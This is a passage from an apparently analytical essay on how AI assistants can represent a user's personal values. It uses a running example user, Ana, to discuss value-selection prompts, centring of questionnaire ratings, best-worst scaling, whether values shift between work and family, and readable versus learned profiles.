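In one study, Poole and Jahanbakhsh then asked 51 participants to rate, on a six-point scale, how strongly some of the answers expressed particular values. Adding the selected values to the prompt raised the ratings for those values by only 0.19 points, to 4.62, and left the ratings for other values almost unchanged. The participants didn't see answers from the fine-tuned model, for which the automatic ratings suggest a larger effect.

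People's ratings for logic also fell less than the automatic judge's. On average, people rated the ordinary model's answers 4.10 for logic, answers with selected values 4.04, and answers with both selected values and fine-tuning 3.88. The automatic judge's average for the same answers fell from 3.97 to 3.41. But people agreed only weakly with one another about logic, so their ratings don't establish how much the reasoning suffered.

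None of these measures shows whether users would like the advice or benefit from it. The study deliberately measures whether an answer expresses a person's values rather than whether the person would choose it.

The main measure also favors the selection method to some extent. It covers only the values that the relevance classifier linked to a request, and the same classifier picks the values for the selection method's prompt. That prompt therefore indicates which values will be measured, while the full-profile prompt doesn't. If the classifier misses a value that matters to the user, the selection method's prompt leaves it out and the measure doesn't reflect the omission.

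### Values that models resist

Personalization worked better for some users than for others, as the table shows for Llama-3.1-8B, with users grouped by their most important value.

| User's top value | No personalization | Selected values | Selected values and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Caring | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Achievement | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Dominance | −0.04 | 0.23 | 0.41 |

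Self-enhancement values, such as achievement and dominance, were the hardest for the model to express. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect this is because the model was trained to be cautious and considerate. Users who put dominance first gained slightly more from personalization than users who put nature first (0.45 compared with 0.37), but they still ended up behind because the ordinary model had suited them so badly.

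Their test covers one answer at a time, but an assistant's values can also shift during a conversation. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) ran ten-turn conversations between an assistant and a simulated user. They steered the assistant toward one value while the user pushed toward the same value or its opposite. The opposing pairs were universalism and power, and self-direction and security. Before any steering, all three assistants leaned toward universalism and self-direction, as measured from their activations.

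When the assistant and the user pushed in opposite directions, the value that the model already favored prevailed in 39 of 48 cases, and it made little difference which of the two was pushing for it. The count may exaggerate how strongly the model resists steering, because it records only which value was stronger on average. For example, if steering moves a model halfway from universalism toward power, universalism is still counted as the stronger value.

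Early success also often faded. In one condition, an instruction told Qwen3-14B to favor self-direction while the user argued for security. Its first reply leaned strongly toward self-direction, scoring 2.1, but later replies scored only 0.1 to 0.4. Steering through activations tended to last longer, but sometimes made the model repeat itself endlessly. When Liscio and colleagues used it to push Qwen toward security, coherence in one condition fell from about 84 to 25 out of 100.

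Real users may push less consistently than a simulated one. Still, these results suggest that one good answer doesn't show that an assistant will keep to a user's values. If the tendency to favor universalism over power also applies to care over achievement, Ana's assistant might give balanced advice at first and then drift toward telling her to stay with her father.

### One selection for Ana

Suppose Ana's average rating on the PVQ is 4.4, as before, and she asks about the job abroad. The table shows invented scores for six of her nineteen values.

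| Value | Ana's centred score (u) | Relevance (r) | Product (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 1.60 | 1 | 1.60 |
| Achievement | 1.27 | 1 | 1.27 |
| Dependability | 0.93 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Tradition | −0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Stimulation | −0.73 | 0.5 | −0.37 |
| Resources | −1.07 | 1 | −1.07 |

The system selects caring and achievement and lists resources and stimulation as lower priorities. This is a good summary of what is at stake for her. The model receives her two strongest values by name, whereas a slider or a point on Schwartz's circle would have made them cancel out.

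If the two selected values are in tension, they might still partly offset each other in the versions that change the model, as Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge, because those versions add the values' effects together. Their prompts also require the model to take a clear side, even when the choice is close. That doesn't suit Ana, who wants to see what she would give up with each option.

The prompt also leaves out how strongly Ana holds her values. It uses the phrase "STRONGLY values" for both selected values, whatever their scores. A user who rates everything about the same, with caring and achievement slightly above the rest, could get the same wording as Ana. The full-profile prompt avoids this by sorting values into five bands by score.

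### When priorities reverse

Ana puts achievement first at work and care first in family matters. Suppose she asks whether to work overtime on the evening of her father's checkup, and later whether to skip a work deadline to visit him. Caring and achievement are central to both questions, so each has a relevance of 1. For any two values a and b with full relevance,

$$s_a>s_b \quad\text{exactly when}\quad u_a>u_b$$

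Ana's scores u come from one questionnaire and never change, so caring scores higher than achievement for both questions. Because the prompt includes both values without their scores, the model gets the same description of her each time.

The order can change only if the classifier gives one value a lower relevance score. If Ana's overtime question didn't mention her father, caring might get 0.5. Its product would then be 0.80, below achievement's 1.27. But the classifier gets no information about who is asking. A user with the same value scores as Ana would therefore get the same order, even if that user puts care first at work and achievement first at home. Poole and Jahanbakhsh list the use of the same relevance scores for every user as a limitation and suggest personalizing them.

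Their main measure has the same limitation, because it compares every answer with one fixed order of values. An answer that correctly put achievement first for Ana at work would score lower than one that put caring first.

As with switches, a designer could store separate scores for work and family. This would double the number of scores to collect, which is worthwhile only if enough people's priorities change between the two settings. The system would also need a rule for combining the two sets of scores when a question involves both work and family.

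### Relevant values below the average

Multiplying the scores causes a different problem for values that a user rates below average. In Ana's table, tradition is irrelevant to her question and gets a product of 0, while resources is central to it and gets −1.07, so the formula ranks tradition above resources. It also ranks a low-rated value higher when it is half relevant than when it is fully relevant, since half of a negative number is closer to zero.

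This doesn't affect Ana's question about the job, because two relevant values have clearly positive products. But suppose she asks about a well-paid season on a fishing boat, and the classifier marks only stimulation and resources as relevant. Both have negative products, and the irrelevant values all tie at 0, so the formula would select two of the irrelevant values.

The paper's appendix describes a slightly different rule, in which the system picks the top two relevant values. This keeps irrelevant values out of the prompt. Taken literally, though, it means the system would select stimulation and resources and tell the model that Ana strongly values both, when she rates both below her average. The separate list of lower priorities doesn't correct this, because it includes only other relevant values and none are left. The paper gives no rule for requests with fewer than two relevant values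 above the user's average. A simple fix would be to select only relevant values with positive scores, even if that leaves one or none, and put the other relevant values on the lower-priority list.

### Honesty outside the mixture

A rule that should always hold, such as honesty, doesn't fit well in a mixture that depends on the request. Schwartz's nineteen values don't include honesty separately, and the closest one, dependability, wasn't in Ana's top two. Even if honesty had its own score, the classifier would judge its relevance from the request, before the assistant writes an answer. Ana's question about a job abroad doesn't suggest that the assistant might mislead her, so honesty could get a relevance of 0, and the assistant could then give her a comforting half-truth.

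MiCRo would have trouble with the rule for another reason. It mixes probabilities instead of scores, so a head with a weight of 0.2 can shift the prediction by at most 20 percentage points, however low that head scores an answer. If the router gave an honesty head that weight and every other head scored a lie much higher than the truth, the model would still predict about an 80% chance that Ana prefers the lie. Her assistant would do better to check every answer for honesty separately.

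## Do opposed values exclude each other?

Ana's top values under the selection method were caring and achievement, although they lie on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle. On a slider from caring to achievement, she could have reported more of one only by reporting less of the other. Supporters of poles find this reasonable because they think two conflicting values can't both come first. Supporters of separate dimensions think a person can hold both strongly and that the format should allow it. Both sides can cite survey data, partly because researchers often process ratings in a way that makes values look more opposed.

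### What centring removes

This processing step, called centring, subtracts a person's average rating from each of their ratings. Suppose again that Ana rates benevolence and achievement 6 and the other eight values 4. A second user rates every value two points lower than Ana does.

| | Benevolence | Achievement | Each other value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4.4 |
| Second user | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2.4 |
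| Either user, centred | 1.6 | 1.6 | −0.4 | 0 |

Ana says that a caring person is "very much like me", while the second user says "somewhat like me". Centring makes their profiles identical, but the questionnaire's documentation at GESIS, a German social-science institute, still recommends it for comparing people's priorities and for correlating values with other variables.

### Opposition from arithmetic

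Centring also changes how values correlate across people. Each person's centred scores add up to zero, so a higher score on one value requires lower scores elsewhere. Let $c_i$ be the centred score on value $i$, and suppose all ten scores have the same variance $s^2$. Their sum is zero for everyone, so it has no variance:

$$0=\mathrm{Var}(c_1+\dots+c_{10})=10\,s^2+90\,\bar{C}$$

Here $\bar{C}$ is the average covariance between two different values, and 90 is the number of such pairs when each is counted in both orders. The average covariance must therefore be $-s^2/9$, which makes the average correlation −1/9, or about −0.11.

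The derivation doesn't depend on what the scores measure, so ten columns of unrelated random numbers would give the same average correlation. With k scores, that average is −1/(k − 1), or −1/3 for Schwartz's four higher-order groups and −1 for two values. If a questionnaire covered only care and achievement, centring would make them correlate at exactly −1 whatever people answered.

However, centring fixes only the average correlation. It doesn't determine which pairs of values fall above or below −1/9, so it can't by itself explain why the values form a circle in Schwartz's order.

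### Ratings before centring

Borg and Bardi compared raw and centred ratings in the five samples they used for unfolding and in a sixth, much larger one from the European Social Survey. The table shows the raw correlations between the ten values. The last two columns show the stress, or misfit, when a program forced the values onto a perfect circle.

| Sample | Positive correlations | Average | Lowest | Misfit, raw | Misfit, centred |
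|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 327 British psychology students | 100% | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.195 | 0.155 |
| 69 other students in Britain | 89% | 0.24 | −0.16 | 0.165 | 0.106 |
| 2,261 British residents | 96% | 0.24 | −0.03 | 0.082 | 0.070 |
| 151 American adults | 76% | 0.20 | −0.24 | 0.076 | 0.059 |
| 75 students in Iran | 89% | 0.16 | −0.33 | 0.229 | 0.153 |
| 54,673 adults in 29 European countries | 98% | 0.27 | −0.04 | 0.101 | 0.045 |

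In the largest sample, only one of the 45 pairs had a negative correlation, and it was close to zero. People who rated one value highly usually rated its opposite at least as highly as other people did. Centring made the perfect circle fit better in all six samples, but it slightly increased the misfit in all six when the program could place the values freely. Centring therefore doesn't simply remove noise from the map.

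Centring also removes the largest difference between people. The first principal component, the weighted combination of the ten ratings that captures the most variation, accounted for 27% to 46% of the variance. It correlated with people's average ratings at 0.978 to 0.995, so the two are nearly the same.

In the largest sample, the average rating correlated at 0.22 with having a sense of direction in life, 0.21 with optimism and 0.24 with feeling positive about oneself. These correlations are modest, each explaining about 5% of the variance. The average correlated more weakly with answers to narrower questions, such as how often people attend religious services (0.07).

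Borg and Bardi tested eight outcomes, and for each one the strongest correlation with any single value came from raw ratings. Centring cut the correlation between self-direction and a sense of direction from 0.23 to 0.11, but the one between tradition and being religious only from 0.33 to 0.30. It can also strengthen negative correlations, as it did for tradition and self-reported health, which went from −0.10 to −0.22. The centred figure is about people who rate tradition highly compared with their other values, and is easily misread as being about tradition itself.

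### Habit or commitment

Schwartz, in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, gives two reasons for correcting the ratings. First, some people rate most values very important, while others stay near the middle of the scale. Second, he argues that behavior depends on trade-offs between values. Attending church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. If so, the decision to attend should depend on a person's relative priorities, and rating every value highly shouldn't affect it.

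Research on response styles gives the first argument some support. Borg and Bardi cite a study of people with little formal education in which the five standard personality traits emerged clearly only after researchers corrected for each person's average answer. A tendency to agree may also explain part of the correlations with well-being. The optimism and self-regard questions asked people how far they agreed with a statement, so people who tend to agree would score high on both those questions and the values.

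But the average reflects more than self-flattery. Schwartz himself cites evidence from Finland and Israel that people's tendency to give socially desirable answers is unrelated to how important they say their values are. Borg and Bardi also cite a long-term study that advised against correcting for response styles because these styles overlap with real personality traits.

Rudnev (2020), in *Caveats of Non-Ipsatization of Basic Values*, reviewed the proposed explanations for a person's average rating across values, including response style, social desirability and overall motivation, and found that none had been proved to be the only cause. In his simulation, centring tended to increase errors when the underlying values were positively correlated. Raw scores were biased when the common tendency was large compared with the differences between values, or when the values were negatively correlated.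 The choice between centred and raw scores therefore depends partly on how the values are correlated, which is itself in dispute, and Rudnev concludes that no general rule is possible.

### Choosing the most and least important

Researchers can ask people to choose between values instead of rating them, so that nobody can call every value very important. In best-worst scaling, respondents see several small sets of values and pick the most and least important in each. A value's score is the number of times they pick it as most important minus the number of times they pick it as least important, divided by the number of times it appears.

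In *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz's Values*, Lee, Soutar and Louviere randomly assigned 202 Australians to a standard rating survey and 404 to a best-worst version. The order of the values on the best-worst map correlated at 0.99 with Schwartz's predicted order, compared with 0.73 for the map from raw ratings.

The participants also reported how often they did 20 things, each chosen to express a particular value. Raw ratings produced 86 significant correlations between values and behaviors meant to express other values. Correcting for each person's average rating reduced the number to 20, and the best-worst version produced 28 in a sample twice as large. These results are good evidence for Schwartz's view that raw averages blur the differences between values, at least when people also report their behavior on a rating scale.

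Best-worst scaling has centring built in, so a negative correlation between its scores isn't evidence that opposed values exclude each other. In every set, one value gains a point and another loses one, so if all values appear equally often, each person's scores must add up to zero. In the Australian study, the ten average scores add up to −0.01. The average correlation between values is therefore −1/9 here too, if their variances are equal. Ana and the user who rated everything two points lower would make the same choices, because they have the same order of priorities. The method never collects the information that centring removes, although its developers say it loses no information because it needs no correction.

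The format also affects what researchers find. In *An Examination of the Relationship between Values and Holiday Benefits across Cultures*, Lee, Soutar and colleagues tested whether people who favor openness over conservation want more adventurous vacations. In South Korea and China, 10 of 12 expected correlations appeared when both values and vacation benefits were measured with best-worst choices. Only 3 appeared when participants made best-worst choices for values but rated the benefits, and only 3 when they rated values but made best-worst choices for the benefits. If best-worst scaling simply measured values better, the first mixed version should have produced more of the expected correlations than the second. Using the same format for both measures may explain part of the advantage.

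A forced choice does not always predict behavior better than a questionnaire. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* (Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio, 2018) compared the PVQ-RR questionnaire with a task in which students divided points between themselves and another person. Hanel and colleagues expected the task to best predict prosocial behavior, since sharing points is a prosocial act. The questionnaire was the better predictor of prosocial behavior, environmental behavior and mental health. But it also covers nineteen values, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of forcing a choice.

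### People who rate both sides highly

The German sociologist Helmut Klages treated values as separate dimensions, so his model can represent people like Ana. One dimension covers duty and security, and another covers self-actualization and social engagement. He called people who scored high on both "active realists", and they were often the most common type. Critics objected that a competent person should be able to set priorities among contradictory values.

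Klages's method may exaggerate how common active realists are. It sorts people by comparing their scores with the sample's averages, so someone who rates everything highly counts as an active realist whether they are committed to all of those values or just tend to give high ratings.

Borg, Hermann and colleagues (2019), in *Do the PVQ and the IRVS Scales for Personal Values Support Schwartz's…*, tested Schwartz's value circle and Klages's three value dimensions on 3,272 residents of Mannheim. The circle fit the data from both questionnaires well. Klages's three dimensions appeared in the PVQ data, but the usual statistical criteria supported four or five, and the results from the IRVS, which is based on his theory, were less stable. The paper therefore favors the circle, but explains that it makes values incompatible only relative to a person's own average, so someone can rate two opposed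 values highly.

If holding opposed values causes tension, people who hold them might later change their values. Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2024) followed 7,126 children and adolescents in 13 samples for *Value Incoherence Precedes Value Change*. Those whose ratings fitted the circle less well tended to change their values more later. The pooled correlations were 0.15 to 0.20 when fit was measured against Schwartz's theoretical circle, and 0.29 to 0.40 when it was measured against the arrangement found in each sample.

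This gives some support to the idea of poles, but careless answers would produce the same pattern, since they fit the circle badly and change the next time the person is asked. A poor fit can also mean that someone rated neighboring values very differently, which isn't Ana's situation. And adults' values change much less than children's.

Supporters of poles can still argue that many decisions involve a trade-off between opposed values, and that people's relative priorities are often the best guide to those decisions. But the raw ratings don't support their stronger claim that people who care about one value care little about its opposite. Supporters of separate scales can argue that people often report caring about both, though they can't assume that everyone who rates two opposed values highly is deeply committed to both.

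### One slider or two scales

A slider from care to achievement records only the difference c − a, where c is the user's rating of care and a is their rating of achievement. Ana, who rates both 6, therefore gets the same position on the slider as a lukewarm user who rates both 3. Using a separate scale for each value also records the sum, which distinguishes the two users.

Schwartz's argument for centring doesn't justify this slider. Centring compares each rating with the person's average across all ten values. Ana still scores 1.6 on both care and achievement, while someone equally lukewarm about everything scores zero on both. The slider compares care and achievement only with each other, which is equivalent to centring on those two values alone, so a higher score on one always means a lower score on the other. Ana therefore needs two scales even if a person's average rating reflects only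 how they habitually use the rating scale.

Whether her general level of ratings also matters depends on the answers available. Suppose the assistant ranks answers by a weighted sum, with c and a as the weights. Raising both ratings by an amount k changes the total by

$$k\,(\text{care score}+\text{achievement score})$$

Advice to stay with her father scores (10, 0), and advice to take the job scores (0, 10). Both have the same sum, so raising both ratings equally can't change which one ranks higher. Schwartz has this kind of trade-off in mind, and the assistant needs only the difference c − a to choose between the two.

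Now suppose the employer has an opening in Ana's own city, which scores (9, 9). With Ana's ratings of 6, it beats the earlier compromise at (4, 4) by 60 points. With the lukewarm user's ratings of 3, it wins by 30. If the assistant centers each user's ratings by subtracting their average, both ratings become zero and the options tie. A slider that splits a fixed total weight between the values still favors the new option, but by the same margin for both users. Finding an option that serves both values is worth a lot of effort for Ana, while the salary or the weather might matter more to the lukewarm user.

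A designer should store the raw ratings, because a system can subtract a user's average from them later but can't recover that average from the centred ratings alone. Asking about a few other values also helps. If a user rates everything 6, high ratings for care and achievement are little evidence that the user holds those two values in particular.

### When to make Ana choose

A forced choice is still the right question when the user really can pick only one option. If Ana can either work overtime on Thursday evening or take her father to his checkup, the assistant can't tell from two ratings of 6 which to recommend, so it should ask which she would choose. Forced choices also help when users rate everything highly, or when a service compares people whose languages or cultures lead them to use rating scales differently.

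The assistant should ask for ratings first and keep them when it adds her choice, so that it doesn't record giving up the overtime as a lack of ambition. It should also let her decline to choose. In Hanel and colleagues' point-sharing task, 22 of the 271 students showed no consistent pattern, and the researchers had to leave them out of the main analysis.

It is too early to make her choose about the job abroad. The employer might agree to a later start or some remote work, so the assistant should help her explore those possibilities first. If the employer refuses both, the assistant can ask her which option she would rather give up.

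## Do a person's priorities hold across situations?

If Ana tells the assistant that she would rather give up overtime than miss her father's checkup, the assistant has to decide which other situations that answer applies to. She puts achievement first at work and care first in family matters, so one choice may not predict the next. A fixed profile assumes that her priorities are the same in both settings. Her reversal seems to contradict this, but it has three possible explanations, which call for different encodings.

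| Explanation | What differs between work and family | What a system needs to store |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Which values the question involves | One profile, plus a way to judge relevance |
| Priority | How much each value matters to her | A profile for each setting |
| Meaning | What she counts as serving a value | A description of the value in each setting |

A formula makes the difference clearer. It takes the selection method's product of a value's importance u and its relevance r, lets importance vary with the setting s, and adds a third factor. For answer y to request x, value v then contributes:

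$$u_v(s)\times r_v(x)\times \phi_v(y,s)$$

The new factor, $\phi_v$, is how well the answer serves the value as the user understands it in that setting.

Ana scores 1.60 for caring and 1.27 for achievement. She can visit her father, which serves only caring, or stay late at work, which serves only achievement. If the other two factors are 1, she is more likely to visit. If any one of the three factors for caring falls by half, caring contributes 0.80, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 62% chance that she stays late. The result is the same whichever factor fell, so a system can't identify which one it was from her choices alone.

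### Stability over time

Schwartz defines values as goals that apply across situations. This definition favors using a single profile for each person, but it still allows a value to matter more in some situations than in others.

Longitudinal studies offer firmer support. In *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, Bardi, Lee and colleagues gave value questionnaires twice to four groups: 811 high school students in and around Germany, nine months apart; 129 British university students, a year apart; another 119 British university students, three months apart; and 135 Australian adults, two years apart. Among the students, the correlations between a value's first and second scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.76, and only one of the 30 was below 0.50. Among the adults, they ranged from 0.26 to 0.58, perhaps because of the longer gap or the different questionnaire. Earlier research on people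 with no particular life changes had found correlations of about 0.90 over a month and 0.60 over two years.

People's priorities are probably steadier than these figures indicate, because noise in a short questionnaire lowers every correlation. If the questionnaire's reliability is 0.7, a measured correlation of 0.6 corresponds to about 0.86 between the underlying priorities.

A high correlation shows only that people keep their places relative to one another. If everybody's achievement score rose by a point, the correlation would still be 1. The high school students did shift somewhat as a group over the nine months, toward power and achievement and away from benevolence and universalism.

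When priorities changed, they mostly followed Schwartz's circle, so that a rise in one value came with small rises in its neighbors and falls in its opposites. Bardi and colleagues suggest that this happens because holding opposed values creates tension. Ana could ease that tension by acting on each value in a different part of her life.

The Australian adults who had been through more life changes, such as a bereavement or a new school, also showed more change in their values. This correlation was modest (0.25) but stronger than the correlation between value change and age (−0.15). A parent's illness and a move abroad are life changes of this kind, so an assistant should ask Ana about her priorities again after either.

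The differences may be larger over a lifetime. Borg, Hertel and Hermann's *Age and Personal Values* analyzed the large European survey that Borg and Bardi used to compare raw and centred ratings. Older people rated tradition higher (a correlation of 0.33 with age) and stimulation lower (−0.33). The survey compared people of different ages at one time, so some of the difference may reflect when they grew up.

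These findings don't settle whether Ana's priorities hold across situations, because the questionnaires asked about people's values in general. She could give the same answers every year even if her priorities reversed every evening when she went home.

### Values from moment to moment

In *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues introduced a distinction between value traits and value states to study values as people act on them. A value trait is how much a value matters to a person in general, while a value state is how much it matters during a particular act.

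A later paper, *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019), describes the method in detail. It used reports from 374 people in Poland, mostly young women. A phone app prompted them at seven random times a day for a week. Each time, they wrote what they had been doing for the past 15 minutes and rated how important nine goals had been to them during that activity. The goals included helping people they cared about and being better at something than others.

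The researchers say people act differently from moment to moment because different values become relevant. Someone who values benevolence highly is quick to notice chances to act on it, but doesn't act on it all day. According to Schwartz's theory, a single act can't promote two opposing values, but a person can hold both and act on them at different times. On this account, Ana could keep the same profile and still work hard all day and look after her father in the evening.

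Momentary ratings can't confirm that account, because they mix how relevant a value is to the situation with how much the person prioritizes it. If Ana rates caring as unimportant while she fills in a spreadsheet, she may care less about people at work, or the task may not involve caring for anyone.

The same paper tested how well general priorities predict everyday behavior. In a separate sample of 703 people, the researchers correlated scores on the nineteen values with how often people did each of 209 everyday activities. Four values had a clear pattern of related behavior, six had a weak one and nine had none. The list contained few activities at work or with other people, where values such as achievement and benevolence would be most likely to show. Still, the result gives designers little reason to expect a general profile to predict particular acts.

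Behavior can also mislead a system when people don't choose it freely. Participants reported 13,873 acts and described about 31% of them as imposed by other people or by circumstances. If Ana often stays late at work because her manager insists, an assistant that learns from her calendar could mistake an obligation for a priority.

### Values in different roles

The closest evidence on Ana's reversal comes from *Value Differentiation in Adolescence* (Daniel, Schiefer and colleagues, 2012), a survey of 3,497 adolescents in Israel and Germany, some from immigrant families. They rated the same 12 items, such as how important it was to them to be helpful, once as a family member, once as a student, and once as an Israeli or German. On average, benevolence ranked first among their values in the family, and achievement ranked first at school. In all four cultural groups, benevolence was more important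 in the family than in the other two contexts and least important at school, while achievement was most important at school and least important in the family.

If school is a fair stand-in for work, Ana's reversal is ordinary, and a system could encode it more simply by adding the same adjustment to everyone's scores instead of storing two profiles per user. Suppose a work setting adds 0.5 to achievement and subtracts 0.5 from caring, and a family setting does the reverse. At work, Ana's scores become 1.77 for achievement and 1.10 for caring. In family matters, they become 0.77 and 2.10. With these invented adjustments, the order reverses between work and family for anyone whose two original scores are less than a point apart.

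A shared adjustment fails for people who depart from the usual pattern, so it matters how many do. In *One and Not the Same*, Daniel, Schiefer and Knafo (2012) examined whether adolescents who rated a value higher than their peers in one setting also did so in others. Among 2,008 adolescents from the majority populations of Israel and Germany, the correlations between settings were all positive, ranging from 0.21 to 0.60 and averaging 0.42 in Israel and 0.52 in Germany.

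These average correlations can be read as shares of variance if each score is the sum of a lasting part, which the person brings to every setting, and a part specific to one setting, and if scores vary equally in all settings. The lasting part then explains 42% and 52% of the variance between people. The rest combines noise with real differences in how individuals respond to each setting.

Noise probably accounts for much of the rest. The scales had an average reliability of 0.65, and correcting for this raises the lasting part to about 65% in Israel and 80% in Germany. These rough estimates may be too high because the same items were used for every setting. The researchers also had 48 adolescents answer twice, 24 days apart, and their answers had an average correlation of 0.49. They argue that if the setting made no difference, answers given minutes apart about different settings should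 have had a correlation above 0.49. In Germany the correlation was slightly above that, so the comparison supports their argument only weakly there.

A single profile with shared adjustments may therefore be a good start for most people, but not everyone. In the larger survey, which used a six-point scale, a value's score typically varied across the three settings by 0.83 points among younger adolescents and 0.93 among older ones. Scores varied much more for some people than for others, and slightly more for immigrants than for the majority group.

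For some minorities, a single profile could get a priority backward. Daniel and colleagues added ethnic group membership as a setting in a study that included immigrants in Germany from Turkey and the former Soviet Union. Immigrants who rated conformity high as members of their ethnic group tended to rate it low as family members, students and residents of Germany. The same was true of self-direction, and the correlations for the two values ranged from −0.23 to −0.41. Minorities in Israel showed no such reversal.

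The researchers suggest that these adolescents saw conforming to their ethnic culture as a form of independence. If so, the difference was in what the values meant to them, though they may simply have had different priorities in different communities. The school and family results also have several possible explanations. A student may rate ambition low in her role as a family member because it matters less to her there, because family life offers few chances for it, or because she isn't sure what an ambitious daughter would do.

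### What people take a value to mean

In *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018) studied directly what values mean to people. They asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which particular values mattered. The study covered 23 values, and about 35 people in each country responded to each one.

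Even within one country, few examples were widely shared. At least half the participants mentioned the same example in only seven cases in Brazil, seven in the UK and none in India, where many answers were hard to interpret. Two users who both say they value honesty may therefore be thinking of different things.

Participants also associated some values with a particular setting. In the UK, 28 of 34 participants connected ambition with work, and 21 of 36 connected honesty with relationships. If Ana thinks of her job whenever she hears "achievement", she is rating achievement at work. The assistant would be wrong to assume that her rating also covers, say, how much she values her father's approval.

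A second study, with 677 students in Brazil and the UK, suggests that people agree more about what a value means than their own examples show. The students matched short descriptions of behavior to values, choosing from six options for each. Brazilian participants clearly identified the intended value for 94 of 138 descriptions, and British participants for 110 of 137. The two groups disagreed sharply on a few descriptions. For example, 84% of Brazilians matched living your own life and not following the crowd to self-discipline, while 83% of Britons matched it to freedom.

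These studies show that differences in what a value means to people can be large enough to matter. By contrast, Hanel and colleagues cite research in which country explained on average only 2% to 12% of the variation in how important people said values were. The studies of meaning compared different people, so they don't show that one person understands a value differently in each setting.

### Values recorded with their context

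One alignment method records a value's meaning and setting from the start. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines a value by what a person pays attention to when making a certain kind of choice, and includes only things that matter to the person beyond the choice itself. Someone picking a restaurant for a talk with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but only the quiet counts as part of a value.

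The method stores each value as a card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to, so honesty becomes several values. One person's card is about matching claims to the strength of the evidence, another's is about noticing how a listener might misunderstand, and a third's is about speaking in a way that feels true to oneself. Ana might have the first card for work and the second for when she talks with her father about his illness.

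A chatbot based on GPT-4 writes the cards by interviewing people about a specific question, such as how an assistant should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. If someone replies with a slogan, the chatbot asks about choices they have made and what they paid attention to.

The cards then go into a moral graph, where each link marks one card as wiser than another in a given context. A card counts as wiser if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other, because it clarifies the concern behind the other card or balances that concern with others. GPT-4 writes a story about someone who moves from one card to the other, and participants judge whether the person became wiser. The method ranks the cards in each context with PageRank, which gives a card more credit for being judged wiser than cards that rank highly.

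Klingefjord and colleagues tested this on 500 Americans chosen to match the population in age, sex and politics. The process took a median of 15 minutes and produced 85 distinct cards and 100 links. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own card had ended up in a fair place in the graph. People therefore recognized their values in this format, but the researchers hadn't yet trained a model on the cards, so they couldn't show that one would act on them. GPT-4's stories may also have persuaded some participants.

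Each participant chose one of three scenarios, about abortion, a child who refuses to do homework, or the weapons carried by the January 6 rioters. They then saw a mixture of cards from all three and picked the ones they thought would be wise to use in their own scenario. They picked 38.2% of the cards written for their scenario and 38.3% of those written for the others, so a card written for one question can apply equally well to another. But the system had favored cards similar to the participant's own. All three scenarios also concerned how a chatbot should answer someone. A change of role, such as Ana's from employee to daughter, is a harder test.

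The method builds a shared set of values for a whole population, so adapting it for Ana would mean interviewing her about several kinds of choice and storing the cards with their contexts. It could then represent differences in both meaning and priority. Her question about the job abroad involves both work and family, and the assistant could help her write a card that balances the two, for example by attending to the times when her father most needs her there in person, instead of deciding which one's rules apply. The interview would be long, though, and a separate card for each context gives the system less evidence about each one.

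### Can a fixed profile describe changing priorities?

Gârbacea argues that no static preference model can capture how a person's preferences vary with urgency, stress, confidence and goals. The paper doesn't test this claim, and how strong the argument is depends on what counts as static. A written profile can stay the same and still give different priorities for different requests, as Ana's rule about work and family does.

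The argument is stronger for circumstances that neither the profile nor the request mentions. If Ana asks for advice after a sleepless night in a hospital, she may want a short answer and no challenge to her plans, but the assistant can't know that unless something in the conversation suggests it. Gârbacea proposes that systems adapt to the moment, to the session and to the person over the long term. But it is hard to tell a lasting change from a passing mood, and the modest reliability of value questionnaires suggests that this is hard even when people answer direct questions.

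### Separating the explanations

To separate relevance, priority and meaning, a study would have to follow the same people across settings and measure more than their choices. For each pair of options, participants would rate how much care and achievement were at stake and how well each option served each value. The researchers could then use these ratings to predict the choices, first with one set of priorities per person and then with a separate set for each setting.

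If a person's priorities seem to reverse only because a value is less relevant in one setting, the reversal should disappear when both values are fully at stake in both settings. If the reversal comes from what the options mean to the person, it should disappear once the model uses that person's own ratings of how well each option serves each value. A reversal that remains after both checks is evidence that the priorities themselves differ. Researchers should also test whether adding the same adjustment to everyone's scores predicts new choices as well as a separate profile for each setting does. If it does, the separate profiles aren't worth collecting.

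Ana's assistant could run a small version of this test. Suppose she can either finish a report on Thursday evening or take her father to his checkup. The assistant could ask her to choose once while she is planning her work week and again, some weeks later, while she is planning family visits. The options and consequences are the same both times, so different stakes can't explain different answers. Neither her manager nor her father should ask the question, because she might find it hard to refuse whoever asks.

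A single reversal would prove little, because someone who leans 60 to 40 toward the checkup in every setting will still answer the two versions differently 48% of the time. The assistant would need several such pairs, and should repeat some questions within one setting to see how often Ana's answers change there too. Until it has those answers, it can keep the rule she stated and ask her which setting applies when a question involves both.

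## Does a readable encoding cost accuracy?

Ana's rule about work and family is written as a sentence, so she can read it and change it when it stops being true. She couldn't do either if the assistant stored the same pattern somewhere in her six numbers. Supporters of learned vectors accept this because they expect better predictions.

The best argument for vectors over written profiles is that a written profile of Ana has to leave out whatever is hard to put into words, such as how much overtime she would give up for one visit to her father. A vector also compresses her choices, but it is trained directly to predict them and doesn't have to follow the categories of any language.

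Supporters of readable encodings reply that people can't check, correct or refuse a description of themselves that they can't read, and the numbers in a user vector have no fixed meaning. It is also unclear how much accuracy is lost by using words. Written profiles kept most of the information in raw ratings on the larger datasets, and PLUS's summaries predicted artificial users' choices better than VPL's vectors.

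### Having a history and being able to use it

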